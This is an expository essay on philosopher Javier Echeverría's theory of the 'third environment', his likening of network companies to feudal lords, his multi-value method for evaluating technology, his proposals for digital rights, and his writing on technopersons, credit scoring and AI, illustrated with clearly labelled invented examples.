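# Javier Echeverría on who controls artificial intelligence and how it should be governed

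## The third environment and the companies that run it, 1994–2002

Javier Echeverría Ezponda is a Spanish philosopher and mathematician who has written since the 1990s about life in electronic networks and the companies that run them. He is best known for claiming that networks form a new place in which people act, alongside the countryside and the city, and that private companies rule this place much as lords ruled their lands in the Middle Ages. He developed this vocabulary in texts about telephones, television, bank cards and the early web, and later applied it to algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI).

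Echeverría has degrees in philosophy and mathematics and a doctorate in philosophy from the Complutense University of Madrid, and a second doctorate from Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne, according to the author's note in Echeverría and Almendros's *Transformación digital y educación inclusiva*. He held a chair of logic and philosophy of science at the University of the Basque Country from 1986 to 1996. He then moved to the Institute of Philosophy of the CSIC, Spain's national research council, and in 2008 to Ikerbasque, the Basque foundation for science. These dates come from the career note in Echeverría Ezponda's *Valores y era digital* (2018). His book *Los señores del aire* ("The lords of the air", 1999) won Spain's National Essay Prize in 2000 (Ambrosini 2023, *Javier Echeverría's Perspective*).

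### Three environments

Echeverría distinguishes three environments in which people interact. The first is nature, starting with one's own body, and it includes the clan, the village, farming and spoken language. The second is the city, with its writing, money, schools, companies and states. In *Educación y tecnologías telemáticas*, Echeverría (2000) hypothesized that new technologies make it possible to build a third environment, a social space with a structure very different from that of the first two. He counted seven such technologies: the telephone, television (with radio), electronic money, computer networks such as the internet, multimedia, video games and virtual reality.

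Echeverría preferred the word "environment" to "medium", the more common term at the time, because informing one another is only one of the things people do in the third environment. *Periodismo electrónico y señores del aire*, his opening lecture for a course in 1999–2000, gives examples of other actions. A missile that followed a phone signal killed the Chechen leader Dudayev in 1996. Currency traders working through linked exchanges had ruined whole economies. Releasing a computer virus is also an action, however much information it requires. If people can rob, trade and make war on the internet, it needs rules for conduct, as every city does, and freedom of action there has limits that freedom of expression does not. A defence of free speech would cover most of what matters on the internet if it were only a medium.

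Echeverría, a mathematician, was most interested in the geometry of the new space. A field, a house and a country each have an inside, a border and an outside, and people there mostly deal with whoever is near. A network has nodes and links, and distance hardly matters as long as there is a connection. *La escuela distal* (1998) describes the new environment as representational, distal (it works at a distance), asynchronous and reticular (it has the form of a net). His 1999 book, *Los señores del aire*, lists twenty properties. Rius Oliva's course text of the same name, which summarises the book, goes through all twenty and explains the geometrical ones with a metro map, which shows stations and interchanges but ignores the kilometres between them.

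Buying a book shows how several of these properties work together. Amazon was already one of Echeverría's examples of the new commerce in 1999–2000.

| Property | A book bought in a shop | The same book ordered online |
|---|---|---|
| Near or distant | Buyer, seller and book are within arm's reach | They may be in three countries |
| Enclosure or network | The buyer walks in through a door | The buyer needs a connection |
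| Presence or representation | The buyer stands at the counter | An account name and a card number stand in for the buyer |
| One time or several | Both sides act at the same moment | The buyer orders at midnight and the seller's system deals with it later |
| Internal or external memory | The bookseller may remember the sale | The company's computers keep a record of it, and often of the books the buyer only looked at |
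| National or transnational | One country's law covers the sale | Buyer, company and computers may fall under different laws |

The paper book still has to travel by road, so the purchase partly belongs to the older environments. The theory allows for this. Rius Oliva stresses that the environments differ by degree and overlap, and that a printed book already put its reader in touch with someone far away in space and time. This is sensible, but it makes the boundary of the third environment hard to draw. The list of technologies adds to the difficulty because it changes from text to text. In 1997 it included hypertext, and by 2000 it included video games and virtual reality but not hypertext. Echeverría called the idea of a third environment a conjecture and told his audience in 1999–2000 that it might be false, or at least inexact.

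AI hardly figures in any of this. Rius Oliva's summary of the twenty properties mentions it in one sentence, under the contrast between natural and artificial. External memory is probably the property that contributed most to the later argument. A purchase in the third environment leaves a trace on someone's machine, so it matters a great deal whose machine it is.

### From Telépolis to the lords of the air

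Echeverría's first picture of this space was hopeful. *Telépolis* (1994) presented the networks as a single worldwide city whose inhabitants act at a distance. His *21 tesis sobre el Tercer Entorno, Telépolis y la vida cotidiana* (1998), presented at a congress in 1997, sets the idea out point by point. Telecommunications satellites are the city's foundations, and silicon and optical fibre are its building materials. The internet is its high street, still under construction. Other streets, such as the military network Milnet and the banks' network Swift, have restricted access. Radio and television stations are its squares. A person's "telehouse" consists of a telephone, a television, a bank card and a computer with email. Nobody can live in Telépolis, since bodies stay in the first two environments, but he expected a growing share of work and shopping to move there.

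Some of the theses describe the city, and others set out how it should be. According to the latter, access should be free and voluntary for every human being, and everyone has a right to a telehouse and to privacy within it. People own the representations of themselves that they produce, above all the intimate ones, and nothing should circulate without the consent of both sender and receiver. The city should be civil, with no financial, military, religious or state power over it. Echeverría knew this was far off, since he observed in the same text that most of the streets and squares were private. In an interview with IHU (2016), the site of a Brazilian university institute, he called the democratic digital city of 1994 a utopia, conceived when the technologies were just appearing.

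By 1999 the tone had changed. In the opening lecture he spoke of a clear regression over the previous four years, because the companies building the new space seemed to regard it purely as a market to conquer. He called these companies the lords of the air. Echeverría Ezponda (2000), in *Democratizar la sociedad de la información*, a lecture given in San Sebastián that December, defined them by what they do: they are the transnational companies that build, maintain and exploit the infrastructure on which the third environment runs. His list takes in electricity, telephone and television companies, makers of hardware, software and microprocessors, and firms dealing in electronic money, video games and virtual reality. The "air" matches one of the twenty properties, that the first two environments rest on the ground and the third on satellites and waves. (The image has dated a little. Cables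 on the sea floor carry most of the data that passes between continents.)

In the 1999–2000 lecture, Echeverría said the lords fight one another for control of the networks, from satellites to software, for control of information, which he called the raw material of the new economy, and for users. Users matter both as customers and as sources of information, which they generate just by being present. Someone who pays a telephone bill, for example, has provided both money and a list of calls. According to Rius Oliva's account of the book, Echeverría also held that companies seek users because most wealth in the third environment comes from mass consumption, so a company's fortune depends on how many people it can connect.

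Whoever owns infrastructure has power over what passes through it. Echeverría applied this idea to journalism because his audience in 1999–2000 came from that profession. He predicted that newspapers would reach readers through networks, and that where those networks were private, their owners would have more power over the press than the big media groups of the day. He warned that many of the 27 points in his forecast would not come true, but this one has held up well.

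States, meanwhile, had little grip on the new space. A democracy, Echeverría argued in the December lecture, needs certain things in place before anyone votes: a civil power that stands above the other powers, a division of that power into executive, legislature and judiciary, and a territory over which all of them have authority. He found none of these in the third environment. The "I love you" virus, which had spread that year, served as his example. Did the crime take place in the Philippines, where the virus came from, or wherever people lost their files? Who should prosecute it, and under whose laws? While nobody could answer, the companies set the rules, and they set them for customers. A customer has a contract and a citizen has rights, and this difference is what sent Echeverría back to the Middle Ages for a comparison. (He also sketched ways to build a civil power in the networks,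 a project he took further in later years.)

### The feudal comparison as he first made it

Reviewers of *Los señores del aire* objected to its comparison of users with serfs more than to almost anything else in the book. Echeverría responded with eight arguments in a May 2000 lecture, published that year as *Democracia y sociedad de la información*. The lecture is the fullest statement of the comparison from the period.

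Echeverría compares the companies to medieval lords. They fight and form alliances, and some treat their people better than others. They offer protection through firewalls and encryption, and try to win loyalty with their own logos and services. Echeverría immediately qualified the comparison in his 1999–2000 lecture, saying that the companies are not lords "of gallows and knife", a Spanish phrase for lords with power of life and death.

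The domain, or fief, is the network together with its formats and rules. The lords compete for networks as feudal lords competed for land. When one company buys another, the users pass to the new owner without being asked and soon have to adapt to its formats. In this respect, Echeverría thought, they were exactly like serfs, who went with the land when it changed hands. He granted that users can leave in theory, but wrote that a network is easier to enter than to quit, and that anyone who moves has to set up every tool again under another lord's rules.

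The vassal is the user, for whom Echeverría used several names. He spoke of televassals in 1999–2000. In May 2000 he preferred "telesubjects" for users in general and kept "teleserfs" for the most dependent, adding that the difference was one of degree. The dependence begins with identity. A state gives each citizen one legal name and one registered address. In the third environment a person has many "proper numbers", such as a telephone number, a card's secret code, a password and an email address, and companies issue most of them. The company also decides how users can appear on screen and move about. Echeverría compared the result to a smock that the lord hands out and the serf may decorate. "Today, in the third environment, we are subjects, not citizens," he concluded. He applied this only to people as they exist in the networks, and said expressly that they do not become serfs in the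 street or at home. In the 2016 interview with IHU he added that people submit when they accept terms that nobody reads, which they do because those who refuse stay outside.

The lords collect two kinds of tribute, and the first is money. Echeverría wrote that sooner or later they collect "tithes and first fruits", the medieval dues on a harvest, from anyone who moves through their networks. Some charge children, pensioners and people who entered by mistake alike. Businesses can negotiate a lower rate, but ordinary users can at most ask for a flat rate.

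The second kind of tribute is information, and the argument is strongest here. The company can record whom users call and for how long, which channels they watch, which pages they visit and what they buy, down to the items on a restaurant bill. It can then combine these records to divide people into market segments. It can do all this without opening a letter or listening to a call, so laws that protect the content of messages don't prevent it. Some companies also demanded personal details as a condition of entry. Echeverría called this a digital *derecho de pernada*, after the lord's supposed right to a bride's wedding night, and remarked that many medieval lords entered a house only to raise troops, collect taxes or pursue an evident crime. In the last of the eight arguments, he explained that he used the harsher word "serf" because the lord keeps the record of what users do and the users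 do not have it. Three years earlier, in the *21 tesis*, he had wanted people to own these records.

People who earn their living in the networks are also tied to a lord by their tools, which are programs they rent from him and are forbidden to take apart or change. Echeverría called these workers "sharecroppers of the air" and expected any revolt to begin among them. Users would either seize the tools or build their own platforms, as the programmers of the free operating system Linux had done. He was not confident about the second course, because such communities existed, he said in 1999–2000, but usually were swallowed by a lord of the air or became one.

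## Judging technology by many values, and who should govern it, 2003–2018

When Echeverría compares users with serfs, he is judging how companies treat them, but he avoids calling this an ethical judgement, as most people would. In *La tecnologización de los sentidos humanos plantea un desafío de gran envergadura*, an interview for the Basque magazine *Euskonews*, Aguirre Sorondo (2016) asked him whether technological change was bringing a new ethics. Echeverría replied that the term is too imprecise to use. If anything, he said, one should speak of ethics in the plural and give up the idea that a single ethics holds for all human beings. He prefers to talk about values, which come in systems and often conflict.

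He mentioned three kinds of value that had become more important within a few decades. Ecological values such as sustainability hardly existed fifty or sixty years earlier. Societies had traditionally feared innovation as a threat to order, but now it seemed to be something every culture should have. Visibility had become so important that companies, politicians and athletes suffered without it. Few people would call visibility a moral value, so an assessment confined to ethics would miss it, even though it explains much of what people do online.

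In his 2018 lecture in Andorra, Echeverría traced this approach to the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who a century earlier had sketched a general science of values, or axiology, that covered beauty, health and usefulness as well as moral good. Echeverría showed the difference it makes by revising a 1978 definition of bioethics as the study of human conduct in the life sciences and health care in the light of moral values and principles. He replaced "human conduct" with "activities", to include what computers and robots do in a hospital, and replaced moral values with all the systems of values at work there. He called the result "bioaxiology". He pointed out that drug companies plan their research around efficiency, profitability and the share price, so someone who examines only their morals will not understand what they do.

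The lecture mentions AI only in passing, in a list of fields that bring benefits and risks, so the reader has to work out what the theory implies for a particular AI system.

### Twelve kinds of value

Echeverría built the theory for technoscience, his term for research that depends on computing, large funding and the drive to innovate, and that aims to change the world as well as to know it. Echeverría (2003) wrote in *La revolución tecnocientífica* that scientists never carry out technoscience alone. Engineers, investors, executives, politicians, lawyers and often soldiers also take part, and each group has its own idea of success, so conflicts of value are inherent in technoscience. He thought one can judge only particular systems and actions as good or bad, not technoscience as a whole, and that condemning it in general soothes the conscience but changes nothing.

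He sorted the relevant values into twelve kinds: basic (health, safety), epistemic (precision, coherence), technical (reliability, speed), economic (profitability), military (discipline, secrecy), political (democracy, control), legal (equity, transparency), social (privacy, prestige), ecological (sustainability), religious (piety), aesthetic (elegance) and moral (honesty, dignity). In the 2018 lecture he kept the twelve kinds but replaced "basic" values with "natural" ones. He called the list provisional and allowed a value to belong to several kinds. Freedom, for instance, can mean freedom of research, a political liberty or a legal right.

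The definition of a value matters for the method. In *Axiología y ontología*, Echeverría (2002) based his definition on the logician Gottlob Frege's account of predicates, rejecting the views that a value is a property of the object or something the subject projects onto it. Frege compared a predicate to a mathematical function with an empty place. "The square of" yields nothing until someone puts in a number, and likewise "( ) is reliable" yields a valuation only when an agent applies it to something. Echeverría used "value" for the result of this operation in 2002 and for the function itself in 2003, but in both versions valuing is something that agents do at a certain time and from a certain position.

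Echeverría observed in the 2018 lecture that the power of the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki could be measured and the dead counted, and that military planners could also estimate how many lives an earlier Japanese surrender had saved. People may agree on all these figures and still value the bombing in opposite ways, depending on their position in relation to it.

### Degrees, weights and thresholds

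Echeverría wrote v(A) for an agent's judgement of whether, and how far, an action A satisfies a value v. This judgement can be a yes or no (1 or 0), a mark like a teacher's grade on an exam, or a measurement like a price. Most often it is a comparison, v(A) > v(B), as when an agent judges one instrument more precise than another. Comparisons can change, for example when researchers improve a weak proposal and resubmit it. When several values count, each agent gives each value a weight p, and the judgement becomes a table of terms p·v(A), which Echeverría called an evaluation matrix.

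Echeverría refused to make it a general rule to add up the table and choose the action with the highest total, as a decision theorist might. He followed the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people with limited knowledge and time look for an option that is good enough. He and his colleague J. Francisco Álvarez called their version "bounded axiological rationality". Every value has a floor c, below which the agent rejects the proposal, and its opposite, or "disvalue", has a ceiling C. For example, a machine has to be reliable to some degree and must not break down too often. He combined both conditions in one formula, c < v(A) < C. Taken literally, the formula would also reject a machine for being too reliable, which he clearly didn't mean in that passage.

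If an action falls below the floor for a "core" value, the agent rejects it until someone has changed the part that fails. Falling below the floor for a "peripheral" value only raises doubts. Echeverría treats which values are core as a question of fact, to be settled case by case. In 2003 he found epistemic, technical, economic and political values in the core of every technoscience, and very often military and legal ones too. Ecological, moral, aesthetic and religious values were usually peripheral.

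The ceiling on harm became more important in his later work. In *Ciencia del bien y el mal*, Echeverría Ezponda (2007) denied that absolute Good or Evil exists and started from harms, which he thought more numerous than goods. He explained his reasoning in a published conversation, *En torno a la "Ciencia del bien y del mal"* (Echeverría Ezponda and Queraltó Moreno, 2008). Losing a good is a harm, and so is having less of it, so each good has several opposing harms. On this view, acting rationally means remedying harms as well as adding to the goods people can enjoy.

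### A triage system scored by three agents

Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. (The case and its figures are illustrative and do not come from Echeverría.) The head of the emergency department, the hospital manager and a patients' association each score the software from 0 to 10 on four values from his lists: precision, speed, profitability (here, money saved) and equity. The percentages are the weights each agent has chosen for these values.

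| Agent | Precision | Speed | Money saved | Equity | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of emergencies | 9 (40%) | 9 (30%) | 8 (10%) | 4 (20%) | 7.9 |
| Manager | 9 (20%) | 10 (30%) | 9 (40%) | 6 (10%) | 9.0 |
| Patients' association | 8 (30%) | 8 (10%) | 8 (10%) | 2 (50%) | 5.0 |
| Average | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 7.3 |

The marks for equity are low because the software puts patients who speak little Spanish too far down the queue. If the hospital buys anything that averages more than 7, it will buy this software. But if it has also made equity a core value with a floor of 5, it will reject the software until the maker repairs the fault, because two of the three agents' marks for equity are below 5, and so is the average. Perfect tens on the other three values would raise the overall score to 8.1 but would not change the decision. The floor prevents high marks for speed and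 savings from offsetting unfairness, as they can in a total.

The floor is also mathematically sounder than an average. Echeverría treated marks out of ten as an ordinal scale, which ranks things but does not guarantee that the step from 4 to 5 is as big as the step from 8 to 9. Averages need equal steps, so he reserved weights for scales that have them. Calculating the 7.3 in the table means treating the marks as if they had equal steps. To apply a floor, an agent only has to know whether the software is above or below it.

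Still, the decision depends on how the hospital classifies equity. If equity is peripheral, the score of 4 is a reason for concern, but the purchase goes ahead. Echeverría put equity among the legal values, which are often in the core, but many people would call it a moral value, a kind he usually found at the edge. The same queue could therefore be unacceptable in a hospital that treats equity as a legal duty but only regrettable in one that treats it as a moral aspiration.

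### Who chooses the values, and what happens when agents disagree

According to Echeverría, the agents choose the criteria, but before an evaluation starts each must openly declare which ones it wants to apply and how much weight it gives them. They then argue about the criteria before anyone knows the result, and can see which ones are missing. He applied this to the official indicators of science and technology, which covered spending, staff, publications and patents and had only recently begun to include social effects. There were no ecological, legal or ethical indicators, and he considered this a defect that anyone could point out without an ideological quarrel.

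He expected disagreement to be the rule, and his book describes several ways to handle it. Agents can average their scores where the scale permits, vote, or refer the matter to a higher-ranking arbiter or, in the end, a court. Anyone who loses should be able to appeal and ask for new evaluators. Others should also carry out a "meta-evaluation" of the criteria, the evaluators and any pressure on them. Two rival proposals can also both go ahead, with the choice between them left to time, the market or society.

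These are sensible procedures, and most of them already exist in research councils and public tenders. The last is the weakest, because a patient in an ambulance does not choose between triage programs, and in networks that a few companies control, market success may only reflect how strong those companies already are.

None of the procedures determines who takes part in the evaluation. Echeverría said that when an action affects people's lives, ordinary people are among its evaluators, but he gave no rule for admitting them. In the triage example, if the hospital leaves out the patients' association, the score rises to almost 8.5 and equity rises to 5, equal to the floor. An idea in the first part of the 2007 book might help. Echeverría asks the reader to imagine being a plant, an ant or a wolf and to consider what is good and bad for it, following Leibniz's rule of putting oneself in the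 place of the other. An evaluator could do the same for absent patients.

A deeper worry is relativism. In the conversation with Queraltó, Echeverría Ezponda firmly rejected it, on the grounds that some values are worth more than others and the weights express this. But the agents set the weights, and in the same conversation he denied that any value is universal. The two rules he gave in the 2018 lecture do not help much. He advised agents to act so as to satisfy their values more or reduce the corresponding disvalues, and to work out how far a value can be satisfied in the circumstances. He counted it in the rules' favour that they apply whatever the agent's values are, but this means that a company that cared only about growth and profit could follow them perfectly.

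The method therefore needs some minimum requirements that no participant can bargain away, and these have to come from outside the method. Echeverría seems to have recognized this by 2003, when he proposed building up a minimum set of shared values for settling conflicts over technoscience. To those who thought this impossible, he cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 as a precedent. On his account, the Declaration instituted a system of basic values, so it can serve as a common standard even though those values were not discovered as eternal truths.

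### Who should govern the third environment

Echeverría had earlier complained that no civil power stood above the companies in the networks. In *Gobernanza de la sociedad europea de la información*, Echeverría (2007) used the European Union to test whether public bodies could provide one. By the European Commission's own account, the EU's first plan for the information society, eEurope 2002, achieved most of its aims. It doubled the share of homes with internet access and connected nearly all companies and schools. Echeverría objected to the aims themselves, arguing that the plan treated connecting people as if it were the same as building a society. He also thought that it should have moved schooling onto the internet, with new timetables and ways of working together, instead of just bringing the internet into schools.

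He also objected to how the plan divided the work between governments and companies. The Commission had written that services and infrastructure were essentially a matter for the private sector, and governments became customers. In Echeverría's terms, the EU had left the construction of the new space to the lords of the air, who took the chance to occupy its strategic positions. Neither this plan nor its successor, eEurope 2005, mentioned free software, although free software affects who owns the tools and who depends on them. He much preferred the third plan, i2010, which proposed a single European information space with coordinated laws and made governments promoters of the project. He took the change as a tacit admission that the earlier plans had partly failed.

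Even so, he did not expect a government of the networks. He reserved that word for a system in which one agent, such as a state, has power over all the others. Where many agents each hold only part of the power, there can only be "governance", a process in which they compete and reach agreements. States, companies, international organisations and users' movements all had some power over the networks in 2007. His "golden rule" was to steer the networks towards the public good while also increasing private goods. The rule offers little guidance because it does not cover cases where a private good grows by harming the public good, which was his complaint about the companies.

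The 2018 lecture is much more specific. Echeverría Ezponda went through the 1948 Declaration article by article and extended it to the digital world, as the basis of a wider social contract. The title of his December 2000 lecture had already called for a new social contract. Everyone would have a right of access, including the necessary equipment and skills, and a right to move freely from one network to another. The EU's data protection regulation, which had applied since May 2018, already gave people part of this second right by letting them take their personal data to a competing service. People would also own their image, their voice and what they produce online.

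Echeverría said that anyone who clicks "Accept" today is signing a contract of "technoserfdom". Under his proposal, the ban on slavery and servitude in Article 4 would cover technoserfdom. When one company sells a network to another, every user would have to agree explicitly to the transfer, and the law would forbid one-sided licence terms.

To secure these rights, Echeverría asked for a legislature for the electronic space and "cybercourts" whose authority would cross borders. Equality before the law, after all, requires laws. Companies already expel people from their networks or put them under special surveillance without a trial. He compared these penalties to exile and imprisonment, and proposed that only a judge should be able to impose them, after a public hearing with a defence. Private sites could keep their own rules as long as these respected universal rights and users could challenge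 them.

A legislature and courts with the last word look like government by Echeverría's 2007 definition, and he had said the networks lacked government. The two positions are consistent if he was describing the situation in one article and proposing what should replace it in the other, but he didn't explain in the lecture how to get from one to the other. He noted that the 1948 text applies to the member states of the United Nations, and he wanted the companies themselves to pledge to guarantee the extended rights. He didn't say why they would give up powers he thought so profitable, or who would elect the legislature.

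Echeverría had modest hopes for a worldwide solution. In his view, the United Nations summits on the information society, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, laid the groundwork and then left governance to the multinationals. In the 2016 interview he said that the most people can do about conflicts of value is come to share some values locally, regionally or perhaps across Europe. In a note to the 2018 lecture he described the satellite navigation system Galileo, the physics laboratory CERN and Eduroam, which lets students and researchers go online at one another's universities, as parts of a European Telépolis already under construction. He wrote that it would combine public and private governance, but that nobody had yet raised the question of its constitution.

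## Technopersons, data and algorithms, 2017–2022

By 2017 Echeverría had included AI in his account of Telépolis, a worldwide digital city. That year he and Raúl Tabarés published *Artificial Intelligence, Cybercities and Technosocieties* in the journal *Minds and Machines*. They applied Ortega's philosophy of technology to computers and networks, which they argued had produced new kinds of society and city, "technosocieties" and "cybercities". Their main case is Telépolis, which depends on machines for everything it does because its inhabitants are never in the same place. They concluded that the future of AI is closely tied to the technical support of such cities and their "cybercitizens".

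They discuss the challenges AI will face in these new societies. In *Artificial Intelligence in a New Context*, the editorial of the same issue, Gonzalez (2017) separates "internal" factors in AI, such as its language and methods, from "external" ones, such as the society and economy around it. Gonzalez puts this article on the external side and describes the networks as a "third realm" of communication, a narrower idea than Echeverría's "environment", which covers everything people do in the networks.

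Echeverría and Tabarés ended the article by arguing that the networks will have no shared public space until public organisations recognise how important it is to promote and maintain one. They called this space a digital agora, after the main square of a Greek city. As a prediction, this is too strong. Wikipedia is open to everyone, its editors argue in public about its content, and a private foundation runs it on donations. But it is an encyclopedia, and nothing on the same scale has replaced the privately owned networks where people talk about everything else. AI also makes a digital agora harder to build. A city council that sets up its own forum but rents the software that translates and moderates the messages is still a customer of the companies Echeverría called the lords of the air.

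### From actions to technopersons

Echeverría turned from the city to its inhabitants in *Tecnopersonas* (2020), written with Lola S. Almendros. The book begins with the history of the word "person", which in antiquity was connected with masks and had legal and economic uses. Modern philosophers from Descartes to Kant made self-consciousness central instead. A technoperson is closer to the mask, because it plays a part in the networks but has no awareness of its own. Echeverría and Almendros call it "heteroconscious", meaning roughly that any awareness lies with others.

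Di Gregori (2024), who reviewed the 2023 Argentine edition for *Revista de Filosofía*, explains that people are biological beings in nature, citizens in the city and, for some years now, also technopersons in the networks. This new layer adds to the others without replacing them. It consists of data about a person, which companies use algorithms to build from what the user does. It then affects the user, who did not intend it and usually doesn't know what it contains.

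*Tecnodiversidad* (Echeverría, 2024), an article on the variety of human techniques, describes how devices turn their users' actions into data. Large companies store the data in their "clouds", which are buildings full of computers, and analyse them to find preferences and habits. Each company does this separately, so one person has several technopersons, many of which are mainly goods for sale.

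The book distinguishes three types:

- **People whose lives run through computers.** They depend on digital technologies so heavily that they carry out many everyday actions through them. Companies and other legal persons can belong here too, and so can patented living things.
- **Robots and software.** These have no organic body, but they simulate or extend human mental abilities. Honda's walking robot ASIMO is an example.
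- **Digital characters.** They come from history, fiction, films or video games, and serve as models for the other two types. The robots in *Transformers* belong here, and so does the persona that an influencer builds on screen.

The types overlap, and an entity can be a technoperson to a greater or lesser degree. A farmer who uses a phone twice a week is much less of a technoperson than a teenager who uses one all day.

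The concept of technopersons has a central ambiguity. In *Tecnodiversidad*, Echeverría first describes them as systems of data that users' actions generate, and some pages later as people actively connected to data centres. But a person is different from a file about that person, which can, for instance, be wrong or be sold by a company.

### One loan application

In an invented example, Marta, a parcel courier whose income varies from week to week, applies on her phone for a €6,000 loan to replace her van. The lender's program starts every applicant at 700 points. It deducts 80 for her irregular income, 40 for two changes of address and 50 for an unpaid telephone bill. The lender refuses her the loan because her score of 530 is below its minimum of 550.

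| Step | What happens | Who controls it | What Marta can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Her bank, telephone company and delivery app record what she does | Those companies | Use the services or do without them |
| Profile | A credit agency joins the records, and adds an unpaid bill that belongs to another woman with the same name | The credit agency | Ask to see the file and have it corrected, if she suspects a mistake |
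| Score | A program turns the profile into the number 530 | The firm that wrote the program and the lender that chose it | Very little |
| Decision | The lender refuses the loan | The lender, which set the limit at 550 | Ask for a person to review the refusal, or try another lender |
| Return | The agency adds the application to her file, where the next lender will see it | The lender and the agency | Wait, or dispute the entry |

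Without the other woman's bill, Marta would have scored 580 and got the loan. The lender assessed her technoperson, but Marta herself was left without a van. This is the best argument for having separate words for the file and the woman. In the book's terms, the profile belongs with the first type, and the program that scores it belongs to the second.

The case also illustrates the view, which Echeverría and Almendros set out in the book, that a programming language differs from both ordinary and formal languages because it joins grammar to action, so a computer executes what someone has written. Someone may still persuade a bank manager who says "I don't lend to people like that", but a program with an instruction to refuse scores below 550 carries out the refusal when it runs. Users take part in this language without knowing its rules.

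Control is more dispersed here than the word "lords" implies. A large technology company may dominate the first step, but the lender could be a small savings bank, and banks kept files on customers and refused them loans long before computers. But now more of the file comes from elsewhere, and Marta had less to do with compiling it.

Echeverría had already proposed data ownership and independent courts. He and Almendros also want public bodies to run their own clouds and people to learn how the software behind their screens works. They invite users to rebel, which first requires users to see how dependent they are. A public cloud would give Marta more control over the first two steps, but only a court, a regulator or a change of policy at the lender could alter the limit of 550.

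### What the label does for software

Calling the scoring program a technoperson gives it neither rights nor responsibility. The book treats technopersons as distinct from both human beings and legal persons. A company is a legal person because the law allows it to own property, sign contracts and answer for them in court, and a program doesn't gain these powers by being called a technoperson. The rights that Echeverría and Almendros want to extend to the networks are for users. Their political argument also depends on keeping responsibility with people and firms, because they fear domination by the companies behind the technology, not by machines that take over by themselves. Marta should therefore take any complaint to the lender and the credit agency.

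Echeverría later wrote in *Tecnodiversidad* that he sees persons as more or less stable and lasting results of various activities, some biological and some technical. He added that technoscientific activities have now produced technopersons as well. His general principle is that doing comes before being, and he applies it to objects, animals and people.

The principle explains how something can come to be a person, but not which results of action deserve rights, since a bridge is also a lasting result of technical activity. Echeverría even says in the same article that, from the standpoint of action, the distinction between humans and other animals is not particularly relevant. Someone who wanted rights for software could argue that if what an agent does matters more than what it is, a program that does a loan officer's work should count too. Echeverría doesn't draw this conclusion, and his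 earlier idea of harm as the loss of a good provides a better criterion. Marta can lose her income, but it is hard to name anything the program loses when the lender replaces it. If some future system did have something to lose, that would be the reason to protect it, whether or not it also counted as a technoperson.

The remark is more useful for assigning responsibility. Anyone who puts actions first has to ask who collected Marta's records, who joined them to another woman's bill and who chose the limit, and "the algorithm refused" doesn't answer any of these questions.

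Reviewers have mostly welcomed the concept because it captures something that the older categories of human and legal person miss, and because it allows for degrees. They also praised the book's attention to the physical side of the internet, including the harm it does to the environment. Di Gregori, who is favourable almost throughout, values the book for facing the effects of technology without fearing technology, and describes its remedies without assessing them.

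The book's heavy use of the prefix "techno-" is easy to criticize. Besides technopersons, there are technotime, technospace, technolanguage, technopower and technopolitics, and readers probably don't need them all. Echeverría and Almendros anticipated this complaint and replied that they abuse the prefix because technology abuses us, which is witty but doesn't solve the problem. The third type of technoperson in particular makes the concept very loose, because a cartoon robot and Marta's credit file have almost nothing in common except that both exist on computers.

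Other objections are political. The book dismisses the cyborg, the mixture of human and machine that Donna Haraway made famous in 1985, as a failure. Critics found this too blunt, since Haraway went on developing the idea. They also disputed the book's claim that all citizens are the subject of feminism, and objected that it does not discuss collective rights. This omission matters most for algorithms. Even if Marta owned every record about herself and had corrected them all, the program would still take 80 points off for irregular income, because it learned from other borrowers' data that people paid by the job are a risk. Every courier has this problem, and owning their own records would not solve it.

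### What AI can and cannot do, as of 2022

Echeverría wrote about AI itself with the theoretical chemist Jesus M. Ugalde in *Introduction* (Echeverria and Ugalde, 2022), the opening essay of an issue on AI of *RIEV*, the international journal of Basque studies. Jakiunde, the Basque academy of sciences, arts and letters, produced the issue. The volume is dated 2022, but Eusko Ikaskuntza announced it on 27 February 2023. According to the announcement, *RIEV, 67.2* (2023), ChatGPT wrote "the introduction" and the abstracts under the supervision of Ignacio Arganda Carreras. That introduction is probably the separate summary of the issue under Arganda's name, not the essay by Echeverría and Ugalde.

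The essay never mentions technopersons or lords of the air, and it is much more hopeful than the book. Its longest list of successes comes from medicine. AI could already rival the best doctors at some diagnoses, and surgical robots matched the best surgeons in many precision tasks. AI could also find patients for clinical trials. About 20% of people with cancer are eligible for most trials, but on average fewer than 5% take part, because nobody has identified the rest. Outside medicine, AI could spot attacks on computer networks, set prices and help chemists look for new materials. Governments could use it to fit schooling to each child or to predict deaths on the roads. Echeverría and Ugalde thought independent academics were better placed than large companies to advise governments on this.

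They were more sceptical about language. They said that machines were still far from full understanding, that translations needed human editors, and that no system had come close to passing the Turing test, in which a computer has to convince people in conversation that it is human. This view went out of date almost immediately. The same issue included abstracts written by ChatGPT, and chatbots have since passed versions of the test.

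Their warnings about data have held up better. Medical records over-represent people with good access to doctors, so a program trained on them has less information about everyone else. Removing names does not guarantee privacy. The University of Chicago was sued after it gave Google medical records without names but with visit dates, because Google might have been able to identify patients by comparing those dates with their phones' locations. Marta's credit agency linked records in much the same way, but less accurately.

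The essay's best example is software that some judges use when deciding whether a defendant should await trial at home or in prison. It predicts what the defendant would do if released. Echeverría and Ugalde wrote that such software in New York City learned from incomplete records. The records don't show whether the people whom judges kept in prison would have committed crimes outside, so the program picks up the judges' past preferences. Marta's lender has the same problem. It knows which of its borrowers failed to repay, but not how many of the people it refused would have repaid in full.

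More data would not necessarily help. Echeverría and Ugalde point out that the uncertainty of a statistical estimate shrinks as N<sup>-1/2</sup>, where N is the number of records, only if the records are uncorrelated. (They call this uncertainty the variance, but the rule holds for its square root, the standard error.) With 10,000 independent records, the error of an average is a hundredth of the spread between individual cases. If each pair of records has a correlation of 0.04, perhaps because all the borrowers lived through the same boom, the error is about a fifth of the spread, and a million more records will hardly reduce it. Echeverría and Ugalde were writing about research on materials, but the point applies at least as much to data about people.

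Echeverría and Ugalde went too far in concluding that these programs are impossible to comprehend because nobody can trace every step by which they reach a result. This worried them most in the case of prostheses that turn brain signals into speech or movement, where an unknown process comes between a person's thoughts and an act in that person's name. People can understand a good deal about a system without following each step. A tester who removes the telephone bill from Marta's file and sees the score rise by 50 has learned why she didn't get the loan. Getting anyone to run the test may be harder, since Echeverría and Ugalde also cite evidence that people trust advice from algorithms more than advice from other people, and that this preference grows as the task gets harder.

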